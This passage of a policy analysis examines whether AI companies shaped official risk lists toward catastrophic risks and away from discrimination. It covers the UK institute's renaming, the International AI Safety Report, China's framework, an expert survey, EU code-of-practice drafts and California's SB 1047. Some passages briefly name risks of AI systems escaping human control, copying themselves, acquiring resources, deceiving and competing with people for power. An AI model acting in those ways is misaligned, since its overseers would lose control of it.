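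There is some evidence of company influence. The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic, and Kyle told Parliament that American companies had "led the way in taking security risks seriously". The institute needed the companies' goodwill, because no British law required them to let it test their models. But the agreement was to explore how Anthropic's models could improve public services, and there is no public record of a company asking the institute to stop studying bias. Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed, so American companies were not exempt.

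The political explanation fits the timing better. The companies had much the same interest in avoiding bias tests in February 2025 as when Sunak set up the institute, but the American government had changed. Days before the renaming, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI (Axios, 2025). Britain then joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, which referred to inclusive AI. Meyer interpreted the renaming as part of a strategy of aligning with President Trump.

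The phrase "bias or freedom of speech" supports the same conclusion. The institute tested models for dangerous capabilities and had no power over speech, so there was little reason to deny an interest in free speech except to reassure people who suspected that AI safety was a cover for censorship. That suspicion was common among Trump's supporters. Kyle said the change brought the institute into line with public expectations and did not mention Washington.

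Imitating Washington was probably not the whole explanation, since loss of control remained a concern even though it was the idea most closely associated with the safety movement Vance was mocking. Meyer thought it had been dropped, but in a letter ten days after the announcement Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", and in July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, with Anthropic and Amazon among its backers. Officials could describe uncontrollable software as a security problem, which they could not easily do with an unfair loan decision.

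### The International AI Safety Report

Kyle took his warning from the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of an agreement at Bletchley. Bengio chaired the report and worked with 96 experts on its first full edition, published in January 2025. They included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The writers had full discretion over the content, and one of them was Deborah Raji, who had criticised the emphasis on existential danger in Washington. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft could comment on drafts, as could the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla.

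This is the closest thing to a list by independent scientists with official backing, and it was much longer than the companies' list. The second edition, published in February 2026, was shorter. The table shows which risks had their own section in each edition.

| Risk | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of opinion | Yes | Yes |
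| Fake content that harms individuals | Yes | Yes, with other criminal uses |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Unreliable systems | Yes | Yes |
| Effects on jobs | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | No |
| Environmental damage | Yes | No |
| Market concentration | Yes | No |
| Gap between countries in AI research | Yes | No |
| Loss of human autonomy | No | Yes |

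Bengio's team said the new edition focused on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and would complement broader efforts such as a new United Nations scientific panel. This focus resembles the British government's reasoning before Bletchley and the definition of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act. Discrimination and leaks of personal data fall outside it because they do not require a frontier model.

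The omissions would suit the companies, which might have made much the same cuts if they had been choosing. Most of the six missing sections concern things developers do, such as training on other people's work, collecting personal data, using large amounts of electricity and dominating a market. Several of the companies were defending copyright lawsuits when the second edition appeared.

But companies could also comment on the first edition, which covered all six subjects, so their access cannot explain why the list changed. The 2026 edition also kept its section on jobs and added one on human autonomy, which deals with people who rely too heavily on AI or become attached to companion chatbots. A company trying to protect its products would have cut the autonomy section before it cut environmental damage.

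The host government may also have influenced the report. The British institute that housed the report's secretariat had dropped bias from its own remit a year earlier, and staff there may have come to regard bias as somebody else's subject. Nobody has published evidence of this, and Bengio and the writers made the final decisions. If anyone hoped that a narrower report would please Washington, it did not win American support. TIME reported that the United States declined to back the second edition.

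### China's framework

American companies had the least opportunity to influence a list in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots. In September 2024 a national standards committee on cybersecurity, working under China's internet regulator, published the AI Safety Governance Framework. It is guidance and not a law. Its authors separated risks inherent in the technology from those in its use, the division that Chin noted:

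- **Inherent risks** came from models, data and systems. They included algorithms that nobody can explain, biased results, illegally collected or poisoned training data, and interruptions in the supply of chips and software.
- **Risks in cyberspace and the real world** included harmful content, cyberattacks, crime, and the misuse of AI to obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and missiles.
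- **Cognitive risks** included "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already agree with, and propaganda that interferes in other countries' affairs.
- **Ethical risks** included discrimination, a widening gap between people with and without access to AI, challenges to the traditional social order, and AI that escapes human control.

The framework's passage on control, a few lines below its mention of discrimination, describes systems that acquire resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and compete with people for power. It could have appeared in a paper from ARC or Google DeepMind.

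A revised version in September 2025 gave more space to weapons knowledge and loss of control, and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. It also added harms from the widespread use of AI, such as lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots.

The list in China's framework is good evidence that governments can reach the same catastrophic categories without lobbying by American companies, but weaker evidence that they would do so without contact with the people who had developed those categories. China was one of 28 governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the summit's session on leaps in capability. In March 2024, six months before the framework was published, Chinese and Western scientists, including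 Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI that included self-replication and help with building weapons.

Chinese companies and research institutes helped draft the framework, so industry had some influence on it too. But the risks that appear only in this framework seem to come from the state. An American company is unlikely to have proposed a warning about the traditional social order, and China's ruling party has always cared greatly about what people read.

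The breadth of the Chinese framework gives the critics more support. It covers discrimination and jobs as well as pathogens and uncontrollable AI, which shows that one list can include both kinds of risk. However, it applies to AI of every kind, from recommendation feeds to robots, while the short lists in Europe and America cover only the most capable models. The EU's AI Act as a whole also has rules on hiring and credit, so the Chinese framework looks less unusual beside it.

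China also regulated some deployment harms before it expressed official concern about catastrophic risks. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid platforms to charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits, and require delivery companies to protect workers who get their orders and routes from an algorithm. American policy on frontier AI developed in nearly the reverse order.

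### What 272 experts judged catastrophic

A survey can test the severity ranking more directly than a comparison of official texts can. The MIT FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland led the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. Over three rounds, the experts rated how likely each of the 24 risks was to cause harm at each of five levels of severity by late 2030. They exchanged their reasons anonymously, so an expert's reputation gave their view no extra weight, and the organisers could tell real disagreement from a misread definition.

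The experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations carry on as they are. With pragmatic precautions, they still put it above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

Taken at face value, these figures imply that a list limited to weapons, hacking and loss of control is too narrow, and that inequality and unemployment belong on it. They also give every familiar harm, from discrimination to fraud, at least a one in twenty chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and that is only about a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. A recession that AI made slightly worse could cause a loss that large without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge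 that the thresholds for deaths, money and damage to democracy may not be equivalent, and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind for the same rating.

The five-level scale may have raised the percentages. Someone with no idea how bad a risk is might spread the probability evenly over the levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe, and the experts' averages for the two highest risks were barely above that. Their average severity rating for these risks was about 3.5, where an even spread would give 3, so they were not simply guessing. Still, the order of the risks is more informative than the percentages. Even the order is uncertain at the top, because the plausible ranges overlap, at 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation.

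Power centralisation and competitive dynamics, in which companies or states race to release systems before they are safe (16.6%), are two of the five risks with the highest severity ratings. Both concern the AI developers' own position, and neither is on the catastrophic risk list. A company cannot test a model for a race between companies, so the Forum's frameworks would be an odd place to deal with that risk, but a government could.

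The high rating for "weapons and cyberattacks" is also weaker support for the official list than it appears, because the category includes autonomous weapons, which armies buy and frontier policy doesn't cover. The description of "dangerous capabilities", the top-rated risk, lists eight abilities, including deception, political strategy and self-proliferation. All eight were among the nine in the 2023 extreme-risks paper, most of whose authors worked for AI companies. The study took no money from those companies, but the experts were rating a risk that company researchers had helped to define. Some of the experts had also worked on the subject, including Chin, whose list of catastrophic risks started from what companies test for.

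The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to these risks. They assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies, and did not think company testing alone would be enough.

TechTarget, a technology news site, asked why policy covers so much less than these experts worry about, and gave an explanation that does not depend on lobbying. Ministries, agencies and laws already exist for weapons and hacking, so officials know who is responsible, while unfair decisions and lost jobs result from the choices of many organisations and no one is clearly responsible for them. The renaming of the British institute fits this explanation well. So does the Chinese framework, since a cybersecurity body wrote it, though it also covers risks outside security.

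Andrew Gamino-Cheong, one of the panellists, sells software for managing AI risks, so he profits when companies worry about more than security. He gave TechTarget an example of a problem that no security test would catch, in which a company uploads CVs to a perfectly secure model and asks it whom to hire.

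## The EU code of practice and the removal of discrimination from its compulsory list

The British government could choose its summit's subjects without any company's agreement. The European Commission had less freedom with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, because the code would achieve little unless companies signed it. The Commission published three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025, so outsiders can see when discrimination left the compulsory list and compare the timing with what companies were asking for.

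### What the code does

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act gives little detail about how to do this, and the code is meant to supply it. Companies don't have to sign, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way.

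The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The risk list is in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models. The drafters state in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

Each risk on the compulsory list creates a lot of work for a company that signs the code. The company must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model with up-to-date methods, and estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. It must set measurable levels of danger, and it may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It then reports to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these rules.

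### Who drafted it

In September 2024 the European Commission appointed thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The AI Office selected them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, led the group on risk assessment, and Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the Bletchley session on AI's effects on society, led the group on governance.

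Two of the code's thirteen drafters, Bengio and Markus Anderljung (a vice-chair from the Centre for the Governance of AI), had co-written the extreme-risks paper of 2023 with staff of AI companies. Anderljung was also the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Ideas about catastrophic risk that company researchers had helped to develop could therefore reach the code through its drafters, even if no company lobbied them. That background does not explain why discrimination was removed, because the same thirteen people included it in their first two drafts.

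About 1,000 people took part in the process. At the first general meeting, on 30 September 2024, independent experts and academics made up more than two-thirds of the participants and model developers only 4%, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

Google was right about the numbers, but developers had better access. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, and its German counterpart LobbyControl, reports participants' accounts of the process. The chairs held separate workshops for model developers. Nearly half of the invited companies were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations could not attend these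 workshops, and participants said they never received the promised minutes.

These organisations took part in large online meetings instead. They had to submit questions in advance through a website where others could vote on the questions, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could react to one another only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which defends free expression, said the organisers told the groups then that only minor changes were still possible.

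Separate workshops for developers serve a reasonable purpose, since only a developer can say whether a proposed test is practical. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. But without minutes, other participants could not challenge what companies said there.

Companies may have had even more access near the end of drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission that June of giving a few leading American companies privileged access at that stage. By then discrimination had been off the compulsory list for more than three months, so any such access can explain only why it was not restored.

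### The list from draft to draft

The first draft of the code appeared on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Akin's *EU AI Act in Action* lists six kinds of systemic risk in the first draft: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination.

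The digital rights group CDT (2024) thought the discrimination entry was too narrow. It feared that the term "large-scale" would make harm to small minorities a low priority, although the right against discrimination exists mainly to protect minorities. It also objected to the word "illegal", because nobody yet knew exactly how discrimination law applied to these models.

Hugging Face made a broader complaint in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft. It warned that work on the categories the drafters had emphasised would take resources away from risks with better recent evidence. This was much the same argument as the ethics critics made, but Hugging Face, an AI company, also had a commercial reason to make it, since expensive tests for dangerous capabilities are hardest on the small and open developers who use its platform.

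Discrimination was still on the compulsory list in the second draft, although some later accounts date its demotion to that draft. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists five risks that signatories "commit to treating" as systemic, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The drafters had reduced the list from six entries by moving automated AI research into an entry on the loss of human oversight. They wrote that discrimination could arise, for example, if many organisations used a model to make important decisions about people, or if companies built products on a biased model and so spread the bias. The entry did not cover people who deliberately misused a model to discriminate.

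The confusion probably arose because the drafters also introduced a lower tier of "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy violations, surveillance, harm caused by bias, and large-scale effects on fundamental rights. Someone who remembers that fundamental rights were in that tier could easily assume that all discrimination was there too.

In the third draft, the drafters moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a company had to assess it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Harmful manipulation stayed on the compulsory list with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the final text lists the same four risks.

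The drafters therefore made the decision between 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. In those twelve weeks, they received 336 written responses to the second draft and met model developers. At the Paris summit in February, JD Vance warned that European regulation could kill AI. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, promised there that the code would not create "any extra burden". Any of these could have influenced the drafters, so the dates alone aren't enough to establish the cause.

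### The drafters' reasons

The legal argument for the change is that the AI Act limits systemic risks to those *specific* to "high-impact capabilities", meaning the capabilities of the most advanced models, and that software can discriminate without such capabilities. In their statement on the final text, the chairs called this limit the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk.

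The definition was the same in December, however, when the drafters listed it first among their considerations for choosing risks in the second draft and still included discrimination. Their interpretation later changed, perhaps because lawyers or companies pointed out a mistake. A strict interpretation is reasonable, but the earlier draft shows that thirteen experts who had read the definition did not think it obviously excluded discrimination.

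The other argument is about who should be responsible. Whether a model discriminates depends partly on how it is used, and the Act has separate rules for downstream providers, the companies that build high-risk products such as hiring software. The developer of the underlying model may not know that anyone is using it to select tenants. In the second draft, the drafters wanted the compulsory list to cover risks that a developer could meaningfully assess itself.

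But one of their own examples showed why the developer should be involved. If many companies build products on the same biased model, each would have to discover the bias separately, and none can inspect how the developer trained it. The second draft also allowed for risks that a developer could assess but not reduce, so the drafters could have kept discrimination on the compulsory list and required developers only to measure bias and tell their customers about it.

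Two of the other considerations in the second draft were whether a harm happens quickly and whether it is hard to reverse. OpenAI published similar tests four months later, and the Frontier Model Forum did so in June 2025. The companies may have taken these tests from the EU's drafters, or both may have used the same research, but the publication dates don't suggest that the drafters copied the companies.

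The drafters also considered whether major international documents already recognised a risk, and cited the G7's code of conduct as an example. That code drew on the White House commitments of July 2023, so the drafters were treating a list that companies had helped negotiate as evidence of international agreement. But the G7 code also named discrimination, so this consideration gave them no reason to drop that risk.

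### The objections of March 2025

Two weeks after the third draft, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen with "great concern". They said that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had "suddenly" become voluntary, and that this was never what they had agreed. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, among them Brando Benifei, who had led its work on the Act. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had led the talks for Spain when it chaired the negotiations between governments. The eight came from the centre-left, centre-right, liberal and Green groups.

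The negotiators argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models are subject to the extra duties with the question of which risks their developers must assess. The Act uses capabilities, or a model's size and reach, to decide which models are covered. A model qualifies automatically if its developer used more than a certain amount of computing power to train it, and the Commission can also designate others. Once a model qualifies, the negotiators wrote, its developer must assess all the systemic risks it poses, whether or not they come from its advanced capabilities. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms, once the EU has designated them, to assess a set of harms.

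This answer is not fully convincing, because the word "specific" appears in the Act's definition of systemic risk as well as in the test for models. The negotiators quoted only the later part of that definition, which names fundamental rights. Their letter is good evidence of what they had meant to agree, but lawyers interpreting an act give more weight to its wording than to what negotiators say afterwards. The definition supports both sides, since it limits systemic risks to those specific to advanced capabilities and names fundamental rights among the things such risks can harm.

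The negotiators also objected that a code of practice should not settle such a question, because only legislators may decide the essential rules of an EU law. They asked Virkkunen to reject the code if it did not reflect the Act's principles. In the second draft, the AI Office had already noted that the list might belong in the Commission's own guidelines, because systemic risk had to mean the same for every developer, including those that did not sign the code.

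CDT had criticised the third draft a week earlier for requiring a direct causal link between advanced capabilities and a risk. In a joint letter that month, which CDT (2025) published, civil society groups argued that the draft could not serve as a model for the formal technical standards the EU is writing to replace the code, because it mentioned fundamental rights only for information. They also noted that the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio had chaired, included risks to fundamental rights. The report's first full edition, with a section on bias, had come out only about six weeks before the third draft.

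Hugging Face repeated its November complaint about the compulsory risks. Its position supports the ethics critics' view that the list had the wrong priorities, but not their view that all AI companies wanted those priorities.

### What the companies asked for

The two campaign groups obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. Both companies used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the compulsory risks to the optional ones. The third draft of the code made that change.

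This is direct evidence that companies tried to remove discrimination from the list. Before the change, two large competitors made this specific request together, or at least copied it from a common source such as a trade association. The earlier texts offer no comparable evidence, so a company's wishes mostly have to be inferred from wording that suited it.

Meta's paper is weaker evidence on this point. In it, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" that "poses a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". Its chief lobbyist said that Meta would not sign without significant changes. Meta was attacking the whole code, including the duties on weapons and cyberattacks, and its criticism gives no sign that it preferred rules on catastrophe to rules on discrimination. Google and Microsoft also complained that the requirements exceeded the Act and would harm innovation. Birhane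 and colleagues found that such arguments were common in news coverage of AI lobbying.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a later paper, shows how a developer might oppose the code while accepting most of the list. It is in the German parliament's register of lobbyists but does not name the company or association that wrote it. It proposed making outside testing optional, ending the duty to report "near misses" (events that almost caused serious harm), and dropping a report that developers would have to submit four weeks after first notifying the Commission of a model, often before training had finished.

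These changes would have weakened the duties on weapons and loss of control as much as any others. But the only entry the writers wanted to make optional was harmful manipulation. They argued that it was not specific to high-impact capabilities, depended on how other companies used a model, and was hard to measure in the model itself. They added that another part of the AI Act already banned manipulative techniques in AI products.

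The drafters kept manipulation in the final text, although almost the same case can be made against including it as against including discrimination. This is the best reason to doubt that they simply gave in to companies. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, so the drafters were going against a recent decision by a company whose signature they needed. They also kept a duty to use outside evaluators, with exceptions for a model no riskier than one already judged safe and for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators. Those exceptions resemble two conditions that the unsigned paper had proposed, although the resemblance does not show where they came from.

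The drafters' different treatment of manipulation and discrimination is also a problem for their legal argument. If manipulation is specific to advanced capabilities because better models persuade people more effectively, then discrimination arguably is too, because organisations will trust better models with more decisions. The drafters might answer that greater skill directly makes a model more manipulative but need not make it more biased. That distinction is real but subtle, and it removed discrimination, which Google and Microsoft had named, from the compulsory list.

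Companies can also influence a voluntary code without persuading anyone, because they can refuse to sign it. A participant from civil society told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign, so the drafters had to concede enough to get them to sign. The chairs later wrote that the work had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", without saying what they were. The removal of discrimination from the compulsory list could have been one of the trade-offs or a result of the legal constraints.

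The companies cared more about other parts of the code. A participant from a non-profit working on AI governance said that the industry had resisted outside testing and risk reduction, but that this was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The second draft would have required developers to carry out due diligence on the copyright status of third-party datasets, but the third required only reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. The concession on discrimination was one of several that companies won in the third draft, and probably not the most valuable to them.

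The campaign groups wanted to expose corporate influence, so they had reason to publish the most damaging passages. But they might not have reported a request to drop the weapons entry, because their investigation was mainly about fundamental rights and copyright. The unsigned paper sets out its demands in full, and it includes no request to cut anything from the compulsory list beyond manipulation. Neither source shows what companies said in the workshops.

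American pressure is a weaker explanation for the change. Euronews (2025) reported on 30 April that the US mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, but that report came seven weeks after the third draft. Vance's speech came before the draft, but he attacked European regulation in general, and there is no sign that he mentioned the risk list.

### The complaint about the consultants

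The campaigners also accused the Commission of hiring consultants with conflicts of interest. Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) helped the AI Office run the drafting process. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, while Wavestone was working on the code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells services with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS, a think tank, had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft as corporate members, which pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

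According to people involved, the consultants mostly organised meetings and communications. But they also reviewed or summarised some of the written comments that fed into the drafting, which could have affected how the chairs saw the arguments. The campaigners did not show that any consultant altered a summary or had anything to do with the removal of discrimination from the compulsory list.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement was legal but could be a problem for democratic legitimacy. He also wanted to know whether the consultants had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them. Wavestone declined to discuss its clients, and the other two did not reply.

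The Commission did not answer the groups' questions before the groups published in April. They took the matter to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that they would file the complaint on 4 June. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported the groups as saying that the Commission had still not responded. The complaint was about how the Commission chose its consultants, and the Ombudsman can only make recommendations, so even a finding in the groups' favour would not have restored discrimination to the list.

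The Commission's decision on the negotiators' objection was clearer. It published the final code with the same four compulsory risks. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that following the code was an adequate way to comply with the Act.

### What remains in the final text

Signatories must still consider non-discrimination and the code's other examples when they compile their own lists of risks. This requirement is firmer than the third draft's "potential consideration". Each company then examines the nature and possible sources of the risks on its list and decides which are systemic.

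Discrimination is likely to fail at that stage. The drafters made specificity to high-impact capabilities an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk, so a company that considers bias an old problem can end its assessment there. Whether a risk grows with a model's reach is only a "contributing" characteristic, though it would favour including discrimination.

If a company decides that discrimination is a systemic risk of its model, nearly all the duties for the four listed risks also apply to discrimination. The company must test for it and may not release the model until it judges the risk acceptable. It has slightly more freedom in setting the limit of acceptable risk, because it can use other criteria where measurable levels of capability don't suit the risk. The company therefore decides whether it has to do this work.

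The manipulation category also still covers some discrimination. The drafters wrote that a model's ability to persuade could undermine fundamental rights, "including exploitation based on protected characteristics". A company testing for manipulation might therefore check whether a model takes advantage of someone's religion or disability, but this would not show whether the model rates their job application unfairly.

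### Who signed, and enforcement

By April 2026 the Commission listed 28 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and several small European firms. Google had expressed doubts about signing before the final text came out. Meta was not on the list, even though the drafters had made discrimination optional and softened the copyright rules, so its objections must have gone well beyond those two issues.

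Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers catastrophic risks. It declined the other two, on transparency (how developers document their models) and copyright, and preferred to show in its own way that it met the Act's rules on those subjects. The critics would expect that choice, though one company's decision may owe as much to its particular copyright position as to any view about risk.

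The Commission has had powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by fining developers, since August 2026. It could raise discrimination without rewriting the code, because signatories must take into account relevant information from the AI Office when they compile their lists. The office could send a developer evidence of bias in a widely used model and ask why the developer had not treated it as a systemic risk. The chairs, however, advised the Commission to announce that it would enforce the systemic-risk duties only for risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. If it takes that advice, a company that leaves discrimination off its list will probably never have to defend the decision.

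## What companies supported and opposed in US law

Google and Microsoft made their requests in Brussels through confidential papers. Companies usually respond to American bills with open letters, which make their positions easier to see. From 2024, state legislators proposed some bills on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and others on discrimination by automated systems. If the diversion theory is right, companies should have supported the bills on catastrophic risks.

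### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted their interviews in January and February 2024, just as the first of these bills appeared. Of the 17 interviewees, two had worked in Congress, five were researchers, and ten worked for think tanks, advocacy groups or a foundation, four of them in Europe. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each person a table of mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy, so some may have named one they would not have thought of themselves.

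Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other mechanism. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in nine.

These figures support the critics less than they seem to, because most of the agenda-setting that interviewees described consisted of arguments against regulation. Companies told policymakers that the United States must win an AI race with China, that safety rules hinder innovation, and that open-source software drives growth. Some opponents of regulation claimed that the engineers who build AI aren't afraid of it. Interviewees also described workshops where companies presented certain harms as the most important for policymakers to consider, which is closer to the critics' claim. But Wei and colleagues report no example of a company exaggerating a catastrophe.

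The most specific charge came from an AI ethics researcher, who said companies keep attention on the text and images that models generate, so policymakers overlook police, military and surveillance uses. When someone uses a language model for those purposes, the researcher said, the companies say it "has nothing to do with us". This is one person's opinion, but a request Anthropic made about military uses in California a few months later fits it.

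Critics also complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main goal of AI ethics. If so, companies can narrow the ethics agenda as well as draw attention away from it.

Most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many worried about how much influence industry had. Neither the United States nor the EU was yet enforcing rules on such models, so there was little to capture. Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them, an economist, said the idea of regulation as a barrier to entry did not apply when training a model costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, because they would have little more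 to do while their competitors had to catch up.

Wei and colleagues used a small, non-random sample and looked only for harmful influence, so their study cannot show how often companies improve policy. The work was done at RAND, which is not a neutral party because it has received grants from Open Philanthropy. Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that AI policy has already been captured or that capture is inevitable.

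### A bill limited to catastrophic harms

California's Senate Bill 1047, by San Francisco senator Scott Wiener, was close to an ideal test of what companies wanted. It applied only to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing power to train. It dealt with four "critical harms," which did not include biased decisions. A bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) lists them as CBRN weapons that cause mass casualties, devastating cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, serious crimes of similar scale that a model commits on its own, and other harms of comparable gravity.

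A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. It would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The June 2024 version would have created a state office to oversee developers and required outside audits from 2028. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations.

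The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed the center's 2023 letter warning of the risk of human extinction from AI, but both companies opposed the bill.

OpenAI (2024) told Wiener in August that the federal government was best placed to manage CBRN risks, because they affect national security. It warned that state rules might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

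Meta was more concerned about open models. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* describes a June letter to Wiener in which the company complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of a duty to meet testing standards that did not exist. Google also wrote in opposition. More than 130 start-up founders and the investor Y Combinator did too, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Microsoft told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that it had no position but preferred federal legislation.

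OpenAI and Meta both said they shared the bill's goals, but some trade associations and think tanks disputed that the risks were real. Eight organisations asked Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto in a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), an association whose members include Google and Meta. They called the harms "entirely theoretical" and pointed out that nobody had yet used a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) said it agreed that AI safety rules were critical, but objected to unrealistic guarantees and liability regardless of fault.

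NetChoice's letter called the dangers theoretical, but Google and Meta may not have agreed, because an association can take a position that some members do not share. However, Wei and colleagues note that trade associations generally lobby against any rules on general-purpose AI, and that the largest members may have the most say. A company can therefore warn about biological weapons while paying an association that dismisses the warning.

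Another signatory, the R Street Institute, argues that large developers favour heavy rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. If that were their main motive, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have supported SB 1047, or at least not fought it. The bill would have applied to them and to any rival large enough to threaten them, but not to most start-ups. Meta did say the bill would make it harder for small firms to compete, probably referring to firms that build on its open models.

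These companies' opposition is strong evidence that they did not want the catastrophic risk list turned into binding state law. They may still have preferred to discuss catastrophe rather than their products, but to show this, critics would need evidence that the companies fought discrimination rules harder than catastrophe rules.

OpenAI's letter suggests that the company was directing California away from catastrophic risks and towards the harms it is accused of hiding. In the letter, OpenAI said states could write targeted laws on "potential bias in hiring, deepfakes" and other matters, and offered to work with them. OpenAI risked little by this offer, however, because a law on biased hiring falls mainly on employers. The letter also did not mention a bill on discriminatory algorithms that was before the California legislature that week.

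Some politicians also opposed the bill. In 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, wrote to Wiener with her concerns, and OpenAI later quoted her warning that companies might not release models in California. Eight of the state's members of Congress urged a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

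### Anthropic's amendments

Unlike the other companies, Anthropic (2024) told a committee chair on 23 July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 if legislators made all the changes it proposed. Although Amodei had asked senators for compulsory safety tests a year earlier, Anthropic now wanted California to enforce little before any harm occurred. A developer would have to publish a safety plan and describe it honestly, but the state would not decide its contents. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability.

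Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so rules might lock in bad practices. It said it had found many ambiguities when it first applied its own policy to a product launch. It also wanted to remove the proposed state office, along with pricing rules that it said had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

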